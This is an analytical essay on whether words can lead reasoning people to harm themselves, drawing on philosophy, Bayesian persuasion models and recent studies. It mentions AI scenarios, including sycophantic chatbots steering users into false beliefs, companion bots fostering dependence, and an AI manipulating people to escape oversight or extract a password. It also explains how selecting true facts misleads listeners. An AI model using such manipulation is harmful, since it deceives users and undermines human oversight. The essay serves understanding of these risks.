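# Can reasoning people be persuaded to act against their own interests, and does that limit what AI can make them do?

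## What it means to persuade someone against their own interests

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. Much of it helps the listener, as when a doctor talks a reluctant patient into a treatment that works. But people also hand their savings to swindlers and take up habits that shorten their lives, often because somebody encouraged them to. Writers disagree about how far words alone can push people to act against their own interests. Some, including the economist Bryan Caplan, argue that a person who reasons will turn down any proposal to do themselves serious harm, however clever the pitch. Others think a skilled enough persuader could talk almost anyone into it.

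The disagreement matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system could do some of its harm by influencing people. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes criminals who use AI-written messages to get money or sensitive information from their targets, and companion chatbots that foster psychological dependence because their developers tuned them to hold attention. It also considers scenarios in which developers lose control of a system and the system uses manipulative messages to escape oversight. If reasoning people reliably refuse to harm themselves, that limits plans that need their cooperation. If they do not, a safeguard that relies on a sensible person being able to say no is weaker than it looks. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found many laboratory studies in which AI systems changed people's beliefs, but little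 systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory.

### Persuasion, manipulation and inducement

Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest attempts to change someone's mind by offering reasons, while others also include unfair methods. Jones and Bergen (2024), who describe both uses in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on language models, prefer the broader one, partly because a person or an AI system instructed to change someone's mind is likely to mix fair and unfair methods. The broader use also suits a question about harm because it leaves open which methods cause it.

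Rational persuasion means persuading someone with openly stated reasons and evidence that they can check and weigh. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper built around experiments with human participants, adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny.

Manipulation works by bypassing or weakening the listener's reasoning instead of informing it. Philosophers have not agreed on a more exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving wants Tonya to drop her plan and follow his. He might exaggerate the advantages of his plan, make her feel guilty, nag her, or lead her to doubt her own judgement. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, but nagging is not hidden.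 Others define it as trickery, which plants a false belief or an unwarranted emotion, but nagging need not trick anyone. A third definition, pressure short of coercion, covers nagging but not quiet misdirection. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have concluded that no set of conditions fits every case.

The border with rational persuasion is also blurred. A salesman who states only true facts, but picks the ones that favour his product, gives the buyer real evidence and withholds some. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example where there may be no clear line.

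Deception is a form of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief. The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to language models because researchers dispute whether they have beliefs or intentions. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by using the term "strategic deception". A system deceives strategically if it can produce true statements under some instructions or rewards but produces misleading ones when that is to its advantage. An observer can test for this pattern without deciding what, if anything, the system intends.

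Inducement changes what someone does by changing the consequences, through a payment or a threat, without otherwise altering their view of the facts. Coercion is its extreme form. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, discussed in the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, reserve the word for incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist. Joseph Raz distinguished coercion, which interferes with a person's options, from manipulation, which corrupts the way the person chooses among them.

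A shop assistant who empties the till at gunpoint is reasoning well. The robber has made his situation worse, and he picks the best option left. So evidence that threats and payments change what people do is little help in judging whether argument or trickery can get them to act against their own interests. Bluffs, however, count as deception. When a caller demands a ransom for a child who is safe at school, the threat works only because the parent believes something false.

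### Three readings of a person's interests

"Against their interests" is the harder part of the question to define. Philosophers discuss a person's interests as well-being, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, as distinct from how much good that person does for others.

On the simplest reading, a person's interests are whatever they want now. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) states the underlying theory that getting what we want is good for us, and wanting something that does not come about is bad for us. This is appealing because nobody else gets to overrule the person, but people want terrible things in bad moments. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being*, a furious adolescent whose mother has kept him from a nightclub wants to kill himself to punish her, though he would plainly be better off if he put the gun down.

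Adding up desires over a whole life does not fix this. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. An addict would satisfy thousands of desires, but hardly anyone thinks this is a reason to start taking the drug.

On a second reading, a person's interests are therefore what they would want if well informed and given time to reflect. This explains what might be wrong when an orphan brought up in a monastery turns down a life outside because he has no idea what one would be like. But informed people can also have odd desires. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her.

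Those who cannot accept it adopt a third reading, which holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Friendship, knowledge and health are typical candidates. Pleasure can also be on the list, although philosophers usually treat the view that only pleasure counts as a separate theory. Critics have long called such lists élitist because they allow an outsider to declare that a contented person is living badly.

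The informed reading of "interests" is the most workable one for judging persuasion. On this reading, an act goes against a person's interests if it leaves them worse off by standards they would accept if they were well informed and had time to think. Present wants are a poor standard because the persuader is trying to change them. A list of objective goods would let a critic count every unwise purchase as successful manipulation. The informed standard is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a person would think after ideal reflection. Bengio and colleagues describe a practical version of this problem, in which developers who want to train models to serve users' well-being must choose between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after more thought.

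When a choice is judged also matters. Suppose a broker persuades an investor to put $1,000 into a venture that has a 60 per cent chance of paying back $2,500 and otherwise pays nothing. The broker describes the odds accurately, and the investor can afford the loss. On average the choice gains 0.6 × $2,500 − $1,000 = $500. If the venture fails, the investor loses $1,000, but the choice was still sound when he made it, because the loss became known only afterwards.

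If a fraudster quotes the same odds for a venture that does not exist, the victim also calculates an expected gain of $500, but the true figure is a loss of $1,000. A test of expected harm therefore has to use the facts that an honest and well-informed adviser would have supplied at the time. If it used the victim's beliefs, fraud would not count as harm whenever the lie was convincing enough.

### Five cases

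The last three cases are a donor, a volunteer and a smoker. The donor gives a large part of her savings to a charity after an honest appeal. The volunteer enlists after a recruiter truthfully tells him how dangerous the war is, and he dies in it. The smoker starts because advertisements have linked cigarettes with vigour. The table gives a verdict for each case on each reading, judged at the time of the choice.

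| Case | What the person now wants | What they would want if informed and reflective | What is good for them whatever they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | In line with interests | In line, if the wish to give survives reflection | Disputed: does generosity benefit the giver? |
| Volunteer soldier | In line | In line, if the wish to serve survives reflection | Against, unless virtue outweighs the risk to his life |
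| Smoker | In line | Against, for anyone who would rather not have started | Against, if health is on the list |
| Investor who loses a fair bet | In line | In line; the loss is bad luck | In line; the loss is bad luck |
| Fraud victim | In line with the wish to pay, against the wish to profit | Against | Against |

The investor and the fraud victim are easy to classify, but smokers are a mixed case. On the informed reading, a smoker acts against his interests if he believed the advertisement or would have refused cigarettes had he foreseen the addiction. He does not if he knows the medical facts and still prefers cigarettes to extra years of life.

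Philosophers disagree about whether the donor and the soldier act against their own interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being compares visiting the dentist with giving blood. Both hurt a little, but the dentist's patient accepts pain now to avoid pain later, while the person giving blood makes a small sacrifice. Whether the giver gets anything back depends on whether being good is good for you. Aristotle thought it was, and that a virtuous choice therefore always serves the person who makes it. If well-being consists of pleasure or power instead, the donor who gives money has simply lost it.

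In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold argued against theories that equate a person's self-interest with what that person most wants to do, all things considered. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades may want to do exactly that, knowing the result. Such theories then seem to imply that he sacrificed nothing, and that self-sacrifice is impossible. Heathwood has tried to show that a theory based on actual desires can allow for these cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on egoism raises another possibility, which is to count only self-regarding desires towards welfare, so that the soldier's death is a loss to him after all.

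Whether the sceptic's claim has any content depends on what counts as a person's interests. If sacrifice for others counts as acting against one's interests, the claim that nobody can talk a reasonable person into it is trivially false, because honest appeals recruit donors and soldiers all the time. If whatever people choose counts as serving their interests, the claim is true by definition. A teaching page from Lander University uses the grenade case to make the same objection to psychological egoism, the doctrine that each person ultimately aims only at their own welfare. Once the egoist insists that the dead soldier must have been serving himself, no observation could count against the doctrine.

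To test the claim, we need cases in which the person would reject the act if they knew the facts and had time to think. The fraud victim and many smokers meet that condition, but a willing donor and the volunteer do not. If the recruiter lied to the volunteer about the danger or the cause, however, his case is much more like the fraud victim's.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. Process harm is the attempt to subvert the listener's reasoning, which they treat as harmful regardless of the result. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and the resulting belief or action damages the listener's self-interest.

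Manipulation and harm can occur separately. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. Irving keeps her away by playing on her emotions. She is better off, but most people would still think an honest conversation would have been better. The investor, by contrast, lost $1,000 even though the broker was candid throughout.

The European Union's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Their own evaluation also counts attempts at manipulation, partly because a developer can observe a model's behaviour before release, when nobody has yet been harmed. The sceptic's claim is about outcomes, so a chatbot that uses guilt and false urgency in every conversation is no evidence against it if users ignore the chatbot. A change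 in someone's opinion on public policy is also weak evidence, since the new opinion may not harm that person's interests.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest version of the claim is that no one can persuade a reasoning person to act against their own interests. A single clear counterexample would refute it, provided that we define who counts as "reasoning" in advance, for instance as adults who manage their affairs competently. If a defender decides afterwards that anyone who fell for a lie cannot have been reasoning, the claim becomes as empty as the egoist's.

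A weaker version of the claim is that reasoning people are rarely persuaded to act seriously against their own interests. Reports of victims, even many of them, do not refute this. Testing it requires counting both the people persuaders reached and those who gave in, and deciding how much harm counts as serious. Even if such persuasion rarely succeeds, it can harm many people if the persuader reaches enough of them.

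The remaining version of the claim is that it is hard to persuade a chosen person, on demand, to act against their own interests. The rarity of serious manipulation doesn't establish this, because it might be rare only because few skilled people attempt it. Manipulation could also be common even if it usually fails with any given person. A swindle that works on one stranger in twenty would still make a criminal rich, because the swindler doesn't care which strangers fall for it. But an AI system that needed one named engineer to hand over a password would have to persuade that particular engineer.

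## The argument that a reasoning person cannot be talked into self-harm

Caplan made the sceptic's claim in an interview about AI with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast. Wiblin raised Caplan's doubts about how far even a superintelligent machine could predict or manipulate people. Caplan replied that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said, and Wiblin agreed.

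The remark covers one man, one act and a very short message. Someone could accept it and still think that an AI system could persuade Caplan to hand over his savings over a month. Caplan himself allows for slow influence. Earlier in the interview he says that a psychologically normal person who follows a very biased news source for long enough will find it hard not to absorb the bias, even after noticing it, because correcting for it takes constant effort. So he thinks words can influence people, but can't make someone do something so obviously bad for them.

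A version of this argument appears in Plato's *Protagoras*, where Socrates disputes the common opinion that people often know what is best but do something else because pleasure or fear overcomes them. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that pleasure is what makes a life good. A person "overcome by pleasure" then accepts a larger harm later in exchange for a small good now, and Socrates thinks nobody would do so after measuring both correctly. Near pleasures look bigger than distant ones, as near objects do, so apparent weakness is a mistake in measurement. He concludes that no one willingly goes towards what they believe to be bad.

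That conclusion still allows a person who measures wrongly to choose the worse option, and a persuader may have supplied the wrong measurements. Plato recognizes this danger early in the dialogue, when Socrates warns Hippocrates that the sophists, who taught argument for a fee, praise everything they sell, as food merchants do, whether or not it is good for the buyer. An argument that words cannot lead to self-harm therefore needs a premise about how people form beliefs as well as one about how they choose.

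### Four premises

Caplan did not spell out an argument, but these four premises would support his claim and extend it to messages of any length:

1. Words change what a person does only by changing what that person believes or wants.
2. A reasoning person believes what the evidence supports and discounts what interested speakers say.
3. A reasoning person does what they judge best for themselves.
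4. For an ordinary person, no honest evidence makes grave self-harm look best.

If all four hold, and the person's basic wants stay fixed, words alone cannot lead an ordinary reasoning person to do themselves grave harm.

The opening premise leaves inducement aside. The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) does the same and studies only persuasion that changes beliefs. The premise also covers wants, because a speaker might make people care about something new. A phrase that triggered an action like a reflex, without changing beliefs or wants, would refute the premise.

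The premise about choice adapts Socrates' conclusion to people who are unsure what will happen and so pick the option with the best expected result. The words "for themselves" exclude soldiers and donors who willingly accept harm for the sake of others. The premise about honest evidence is a claim about ordinary lives, and it has exceptions, such as a climber pinned under a boulder who may have excellent evidence for cutting off his own arm. This premise is very plausible for suicide and much less so for a risky investment, which honest evidence often favours.

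The argument depends mostly on its premise about belief. Forged accounts support the belief that a company is sound, until the reader has reason to suspect forgery. So the argument can get from "no honest evidence would do it" to "no message would do it" only if reasoning people discount dishonest messages well enough. Economists and philosophers have worked out how well an ideal reasoner could do this. This reasoner, called the Bayesian listener, revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires and then picks the option with the best expected result.

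### Why free information is worth having

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that such a reasoner never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* and finds forerunners in work by Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

Suppose a person must choose one of several acts A₁, A₂ and so on, and which act is best depends on which of the hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on is true. Write uᵢⱼ for the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true, meaning how good the result would be by that person's own standards. Before choosing, the person can make a free observation, which will have one of the outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. Good's inequality is:

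Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

The left side is the expected utility of looking before choosing. For each possible outcome of the observation, the person picks the act that is best given that outcome, and the sum weights the results by their probability. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act without looking. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who looks can still choose that same act after every outcome. It is larger unless a single act is best after every outcome.

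The earlier investor's $1,000 stake has a 60 per cent chance of returning $2,500, which gives him an expected gain of $500. Suppose an accountant offers to examine the venture for free, and that she approves 90 per cent of ventures that succeed and 20 per cent of those that fail. He then has a 54 per cent chance of getting her approval and making $1,500, and an 8 per cent chance of getting her approval and losing $1,000. If she disapproves, he keeps his money. His expected gain rises to 0.54 × $1,500 − 0.08 × $1,000 = $730.

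The extra $230 is the expected loss he avoids by staying out after a bad report. But he gains only on average, because there is a 6 per cent chance that the accountant warns him off a venture that would have succeeded.

A persuader's message is also a kind of observation. If a listener knows how often a salesman says "this is sound" about good ventures and about bad ones, she can treat his words as the investor treats the accountant's report. If he says it equally often about both, she can ignore him and be no worse off than if he had said nothing.

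In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out the proof's assumptions. One is that observing does not change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. The person must also expect to learn correctly from the result and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who would do better not to look, because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes.

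Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds when a person cannot say exactly what they learned and the experience only leaves them more or less confident, as long as they trust the change in advance. Roughly, this means that if they suppose they will end up 80 per cent sure of something, they must already regard it as 80 per cent likely on that supposition. Someone about to meet a skilled manipulator may not have this trust, and then Good's theorem gives them no reason to listen.

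Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, calls Good's conclusion, as he stated it, "clearly false". Wheeler describes the traditional Bayesian view that supposed exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning, so the information was never free. The disagreement matters little for persuasion, because on either description a person who expects a conversation to damage their judgement has a reason to avoid it.

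### Messages from interested speakers

Good's theorem does not settle how much a self-interested speaker can communicate, which depends on what the speaker is able to do. Kamenica and Gentzkow describe two kinds of earlier model. In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the speaker can send any message without penalty, whatever he knows. In models that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981, he must tell the truth but can leave some of it out.

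Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and cannot be checked. A seller who earns the same commission on every car would say every car was in good condition if buyers believed him. Buyers who understand his position therefore learn nothing from this claim, and he cannot mislead them with it.

When interests partly overlap, people can communicate some information. Suppose the right amount for a client to invest is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to $1,000, and only her adviser knows it. He wants her to invest $100 more than is right. If she trusted his exact figures, he would add $100 to each one. Once she learned to subtract the $100, he would add more.

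A vaguer message can still be credible. The adviser says "a small amount" when the right figure is below $300 and "a large amount" when it is above. The client invests the midpoint of the range she infers, which is $150 or $650. When the right figure is exactly $300, the adviser would like her to invest $400, which is equally far from both midpoints. He therefore prefers that she invest $150 when the right figure is below $300 and $650 when it is above, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted her to overinvest by $250 or more, no dividing line would remove his reason to lie, and she would have to ignore him.

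A speaker who wants a listener to come to serious harm shares almost no interests with them. A listener who knows this can ignore whatever the speaker merely asserts. But this protection depends on knowing what the speaker wants, which swindlers hide.

Milgrom's argument applies to speakers who cannot lie but can stay silent. Suppose used cars are worth $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000, in equal numbers, and buyers know that each seller has an inspection report proving the car's value. If buyers paid the average of $5,500 for a car without a report, every seller with a car worth $6,000 or more would produce one. The remaining cars would be worth $3,000 on average, so the owners of $4,000 and $5,000 cars would produce theirs too. This continues until only the $1,000 cars come without a report. Buyers then assume the worst about any car without a report, so sellers gain nothing by staying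 silent.

The same reasoning weakens a misleading selection of true facts. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Caplan borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Michael Huemer about a school that spends all day teaching its pupils true stories that show Jews in a bad light. Together, the stories give a false picture. A pupil who knew how the school chose them would realise that as many such stories could be found about any large group, and so would learn nothing about how Jews compare with anyone else. Caplan uses the example because he thinks news audiences mostly fail to make this correction.

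### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow study a speaker who cannot lie or conceal a result but decides what to investigate. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the right verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts only if guilt is at least 50 per cent likely.

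Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 per cent who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing whom to question and which forensic tests to order. His best design incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of the innocent ones, and clears the rest. He must report the result in full, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

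Among 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation clears 40 of the innocent, and the judge acquits them because no guilty defendant gets that result. It incriminates the other 60, of whom 30 are guilty. To the judge, each of these 60 is 50 per cent likely to be guilty, so she has no preference between the verdicts. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she then convicts them, as the prosecutor wants. If she did not, he could clear one more innocent defendant, which would make guilt slightly more likely than not for the remaining 59.

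| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best design | 60 | 30 | 0 | 70 |

The prosecutor has raised the judge's convictions from zero to 60, and she is still right 70 per cent of the time. He has replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, which she counts as equally bad, so he has changed her decisions without harming her by her own standards. The 30 innocent people in prison are worse off, but nothing in the model protects third parties.

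How well the judge does also depends on the comparison. Averaged over all the cases, she does as well as she would have with no investigation, but worse than with a fully revealing one, which would have let her get every verdict right. She would reject each of the 30 wrongful convictions if she knew the facts, so on the informed reading of a person's interests, the prosecutor has led her to act against her interests in those cases.

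He cannot get more than 60 convictions because a Bayesian listener's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average to her belief beforehand. The judge first puts the chance of guilt at 30 per cent, and her beliefs after the investigation also average 30 per cent, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. She convicts only if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50 per cent, so she can convict in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60 per cent of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the speaker gains at least as much in their model as in any other communication game, including cheap talk and selective disclosure. So no other way of communicating with this judge can raise the conviction rate above 60 per cent.

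A more cautious judge would convict less often. If she thought a wrongful conviction three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, she would need to be 75 per cent sure of guilt, and the prosecutor could win convictions in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 40 per cent of cases. He would still gain, and she would be neither better nor worse off, because in every 100 cases 10 wrongful convictions, each counted three times, would replace 30 wrongful acquittals. Robertson finds that a prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to losses, as long as he does not underestimate her aversion.

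The same division quantifies Caplan's claim. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some drastic act is best for her, and that she would have to be 99 per cent sure before doing it. By her own estimate, any persuader, however eloquent, has at most a 0.0001 ÷ 0.99 chance of getting her to do it, or about 1 in 9,900. But the limit is this low only because she starts out almost certain that the act is wrong for her and demands so much proof. A buyer who thinks a product is 30 per cent likely to suit him, and who will buy at 50 per cent, is as easy to persuade as the judge.

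Kamenica and Gentzkow use sales as one of their own examples. A car salesman may do best to tell some customers that a car is not for them, because the others then trust him more and are more willing to buy. Ideally for him, they are only just willing. He then keeps the whole benefit of the trade, and the buyers are on average no better or worse off than if they had never walked in.

### What the results guarantee

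Taken together, the models guarantee something quite specific. A listener who meets their assumptions will do at least as well on average by hearing a message as by not hearing it, judged by her own values and her own estimate of the odds. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms the people who receive it, limited rationality may be at work. The argument from the four premises therefore protects a real person only as far as that person resembles the listener in the models, who has four advantages:

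- She knows how the speaker produced the evidence. The judge knows both the design of the investigation and the share of defendants who are guilty. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know that share, but its judge still does. If the prosecutor secretly rigged the investigation to incriminate everyone, and the judge took it for a fully revealing one, she would convict all 100 defendants and be right 30 times.
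- She can compute without limit. She has to list every relevant possibility, work out how likely each message would be under each one, and revise all her beliefs accordingly. *Bayesian Persuasion*, a LessWrong post with the same title as the economics paper, relates the model to worries about persuasive AI. The discussion there includes the objection that for most real questions nobody could even define the set of possibilities.
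- Her wants stay the same. The same utilities appear on both sides of Good's inequality. If a conversation changes what she cares about, the theorem no longer provides a single standard for comparing the decision she makes with the one she would have made.
- She decides alone. Kamenica and Gentzkow can extend their results to several listeners if each cares only about her own action, or if the speaker can reveal information only in public. The results do not extend easily to listeners who care about what the others do and who receive private messages from the speaker.

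## How a person can reason well and still be led to harm

Real listeners lack some or all of the advantages of the listener in the models, so they can come to harm without making a mistake in logic. The argument depends mostly on the premise about belief, which is also the easiest to violate.

### Trusting the wrong source

A product is worth 10 to a buyer if it is good and costs her 10 if it is bad. She knows that 40 per cent of such products are good, so a purchase would lose her 2 on average: 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The seller tells her that this one is good. She thinks his word is right 80 per cent of the time, so she expects him to say "good" about 80 per cent of good products and 20 per cent of bad ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

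P(good | he says "good") = (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 0.73

The purchase now looks worth 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 10, or roughly +4.5, so she buys. But this seller says "good" about everything, so his words carry no information. The chance that the product is good is still 40 per cent, and the purchase is still worth −2.

She updates correctly. Her mistake is the 80 per cent figure, though she may have had good grounds for it if most sellers she had met were honest. Any figure above 60 per cent would have led her to buy.

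A defender of the sceptic's claim can reply that a careful buyer allows for sellers who praise everything. If the buyer in this example thought the seller was equally likely to be either such a seller or one who was right 80 per cent of the time, his recommendation would raise her estimate only to 50 per cent, and she would have no reason to prefer buying.

She could even learn from a speaker who distorts the truth, provided she knew how he distorts it. *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) formalises a rule that the historian Baruch Halpern applies to the annals of an Assyrian king, which report the burning of a grain field as the conquest of a territory. For each boast, Halpern asks what is the least the king could have done to be able to make it. But the rule works only if the listener understands the speaker's habits correctly,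 and Conradie and colleagues point out that a speaker can mislead her about them. A conjurer leads his audience to think he is cheating in one way so that they miss the real trick, and some con artists do the same.

Some errors do the listener no harm. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that, for one kind of bias in how a listener revises beliefs, hearing a persuader cannot leave her worse off on average than hearing nothing. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) shows that a listener can lose if he overestimates how often his interests match the speaker's. If he underestimates this, he can gain at the speaker's expense. Neither result changes the buyer's loss of 2, which she would have avoided if the seller had stayed silent.

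The defender's better argument is that a drastic act takes much more evidence than a purchase. The buyer was close to buying anyway, so a modest amount of misplaced trust was enough. The woman in the earlier example thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some drastic act is best for her, and she would have to be 99 per cent sure before doing it. She needs evidence that is about 990,000 times as likely if the act is right for her as if it is wrong. A speaker she considers 80 per cent reliable provides a ratio of only 4 to 1. But ten such speakers, if she believes they formed their opinions independently, provide a ratio of 4¹⁰ to 1, or just over a million to 1. So one assertion will not persuade her, as Caplan says, but a persuader who can pass for ten independent sources might.

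### True evidence that someone else selected

A persuader can also mislead people without saying anything false. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a tactic of the American tobacco industry, which publicised independent research that happened to suit it. In the simulation, scientists test a new method that works slightly more often than an old one, which succeeds half the time. By chance, some studies favour the old method. A propagandist passes only those studies on to policy makers, who also hear from some of the scientists directly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In many of the simulated conditions, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

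The tactic worked less well when policy makers consulted more scientists, when the new method was much better than the old one, and when each study was large. Small studies are useful to a propagandist because more of them give the wrong result. If he can pay for 1,000 trials of a method that works 55 per cent of the time, he can run 1,000 studies of one trial each and publish only the 450 or so failures. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly have favoured the method.

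These policy makers treat every study as a fair sample and never ask why the propagandist chose it. An ideal reasoner would ask, just as Caplan's imagined pupil should ask why his school chose the stories it did. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with and without this suspicion. Each user starts undecided between a true and a false hypothesis and talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds. Some replies are sycophantic, meaning that the chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just expressed.

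Unsuspecting users became 99 per cent confident of the falsehood more often with a sycophantic chatbot than with an impartial one, even when the chatbot could report only true facts and just a tenth of its replies were sycophantic. Users who knew about the possible bias, and estimated it as they went along, made the mistake much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot once a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. Chatbots that selected true facts misled these users more often than chatbots that made facts up, and Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selection is harder to detect.

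However, the suspicious user's risk is small. Someone who starts from even odds and correctly understands how the chatbot chooses its replies will wrongly reach 99 per cent confidence in at most about 1 conversation in 99. This follows from the averaging rule that limits the prosecutor to 60 convictions. The simulations compare a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one, so they do not show that a user with an accurate view of the chatbot would have done better by not talking to it.

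People seem to have trouble allowing for how the evidence they see was selected. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their best guess, and between rounds it gave them a new example. Among those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those whose chatbot had no instructions about which examples to choose. If someone guesses "increasing by two", then 8, 10, 12 is a true example of the rule, but it also fits the guess, so it cannot show that the guess is too narrow. The participants had little to lose by being wrong, and more people dropped out of the group with random examples, which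 may have affected the size of the gap.

A persuader can also correct a real mistake in a listener's beliefs about cause and effect, then use that correction to introduce a false belief about something else. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) describes this as "persuasion by nitpicking". It can work on a naive listener where a sophisticated one would resist.

### Why one-sided cases are hard to build and easy to accept

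A listener could look for the facts a persuader left out, but this can take far more work than checking the ones he supplied. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, studied a persuader who has a list of true facts and wants to know whether any selection from it would raise a listener's confidence in a claim to some target, such as 90 per cent. With 30 facts there are more than a billion selections. The persuader cannot simply rank the facts by how much each one helps, because one fact can change the significance of another. A fund that has never had a losing month sounds safe, and a fund that invests in volatile young companies sounds likely to grow, but a fund that fits both descriptions may well be inventing its figures.

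Wojtowicz argued that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that a solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) identified an error in his proof. The proof relied on the special case in which the listener must become completely certain, and that case is easy to solve. Each true fact can only rule possibilities out, so if all the facts together do not produce certainty, no selection from them will. Grastien then gave a new proof that the general problem is hard.

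The result describes the worst case, and Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. His model also assumes that the listener updates only on the facts she hears and infers nothing from the speaker's choice of them. If she had all the facts, she could work out what they jointly imply about as easily as she could check a selection. So the theorem alone does not explain why people accept one-sided arguments built from public information. The explanation also depends on Wojtowicz's observation that people take time to notice what the information they already have implies.

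A lawyer may spend months building a case that a juror has a few days to judge. The juror can confirm that the facts are true and support the conclusion, yet never find the equally good case for the other side. Finding a persuasive case also takes persuaders a lot of effort, which gives listeners some protection. That protection is weaker if an AI system can do the searching with little effort, the possibility that led Wojtowicz to study the problem.

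### Weak will and small steps

According to the premise about choice, a reasoning person does what they judge best for themselves. Aristotle thought Socrates' version of this view plainly contradicted experience. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he describes people who know that something is bad for them and do it anyway because of appetite. He conceded part of Socrates' point by comparing their knowledge to that of someone asleep or drunk, who has it but is not using it. Even so, a persuader who caught a listener when she was not using her knowledge would not need to refute it.

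Economists study a form of weak will called present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose a man counts everything after today at half its value. A lender offers him something worth 6 to him today that will cost him 10 next month. The offer looks worth 6 − 0.5 × 10 = +1, so he accepts. If the lender had proposed the same deal a month earlier, both the gain and the cost would have been in the future, and it would have looked worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. The lender can therefore get him to accept without lying, by making the offer when the gain is immediate.

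This bias alone would not make the man seriously harm himself for a small reward, because he still refuses any deal that costs more than twice the immediate gain. If he knows his weakness, he can also protect himself by leaving his bank card at home. But small losses add up. If the lender returns every week for a year, the man accepts 52 times and loses 4 each time by his own calmer reckoning, or 208 in all. He would have refused the whole series if asked on the first day, because only the first deal looked worth +1 then, and each of the other 51 looked worth −2.

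A series of steps can also lead to harm without present bias, because each step changes the person's situation before the next. Suppose a scheme requires four payments of $300 and then returns $1,000. Nobody who knew this would join. But someone who has made the first payment cannot get it back, and paying another $900 will get him $1,000, so he is right to continue. The persuader only has to mislead him into making the first payment.

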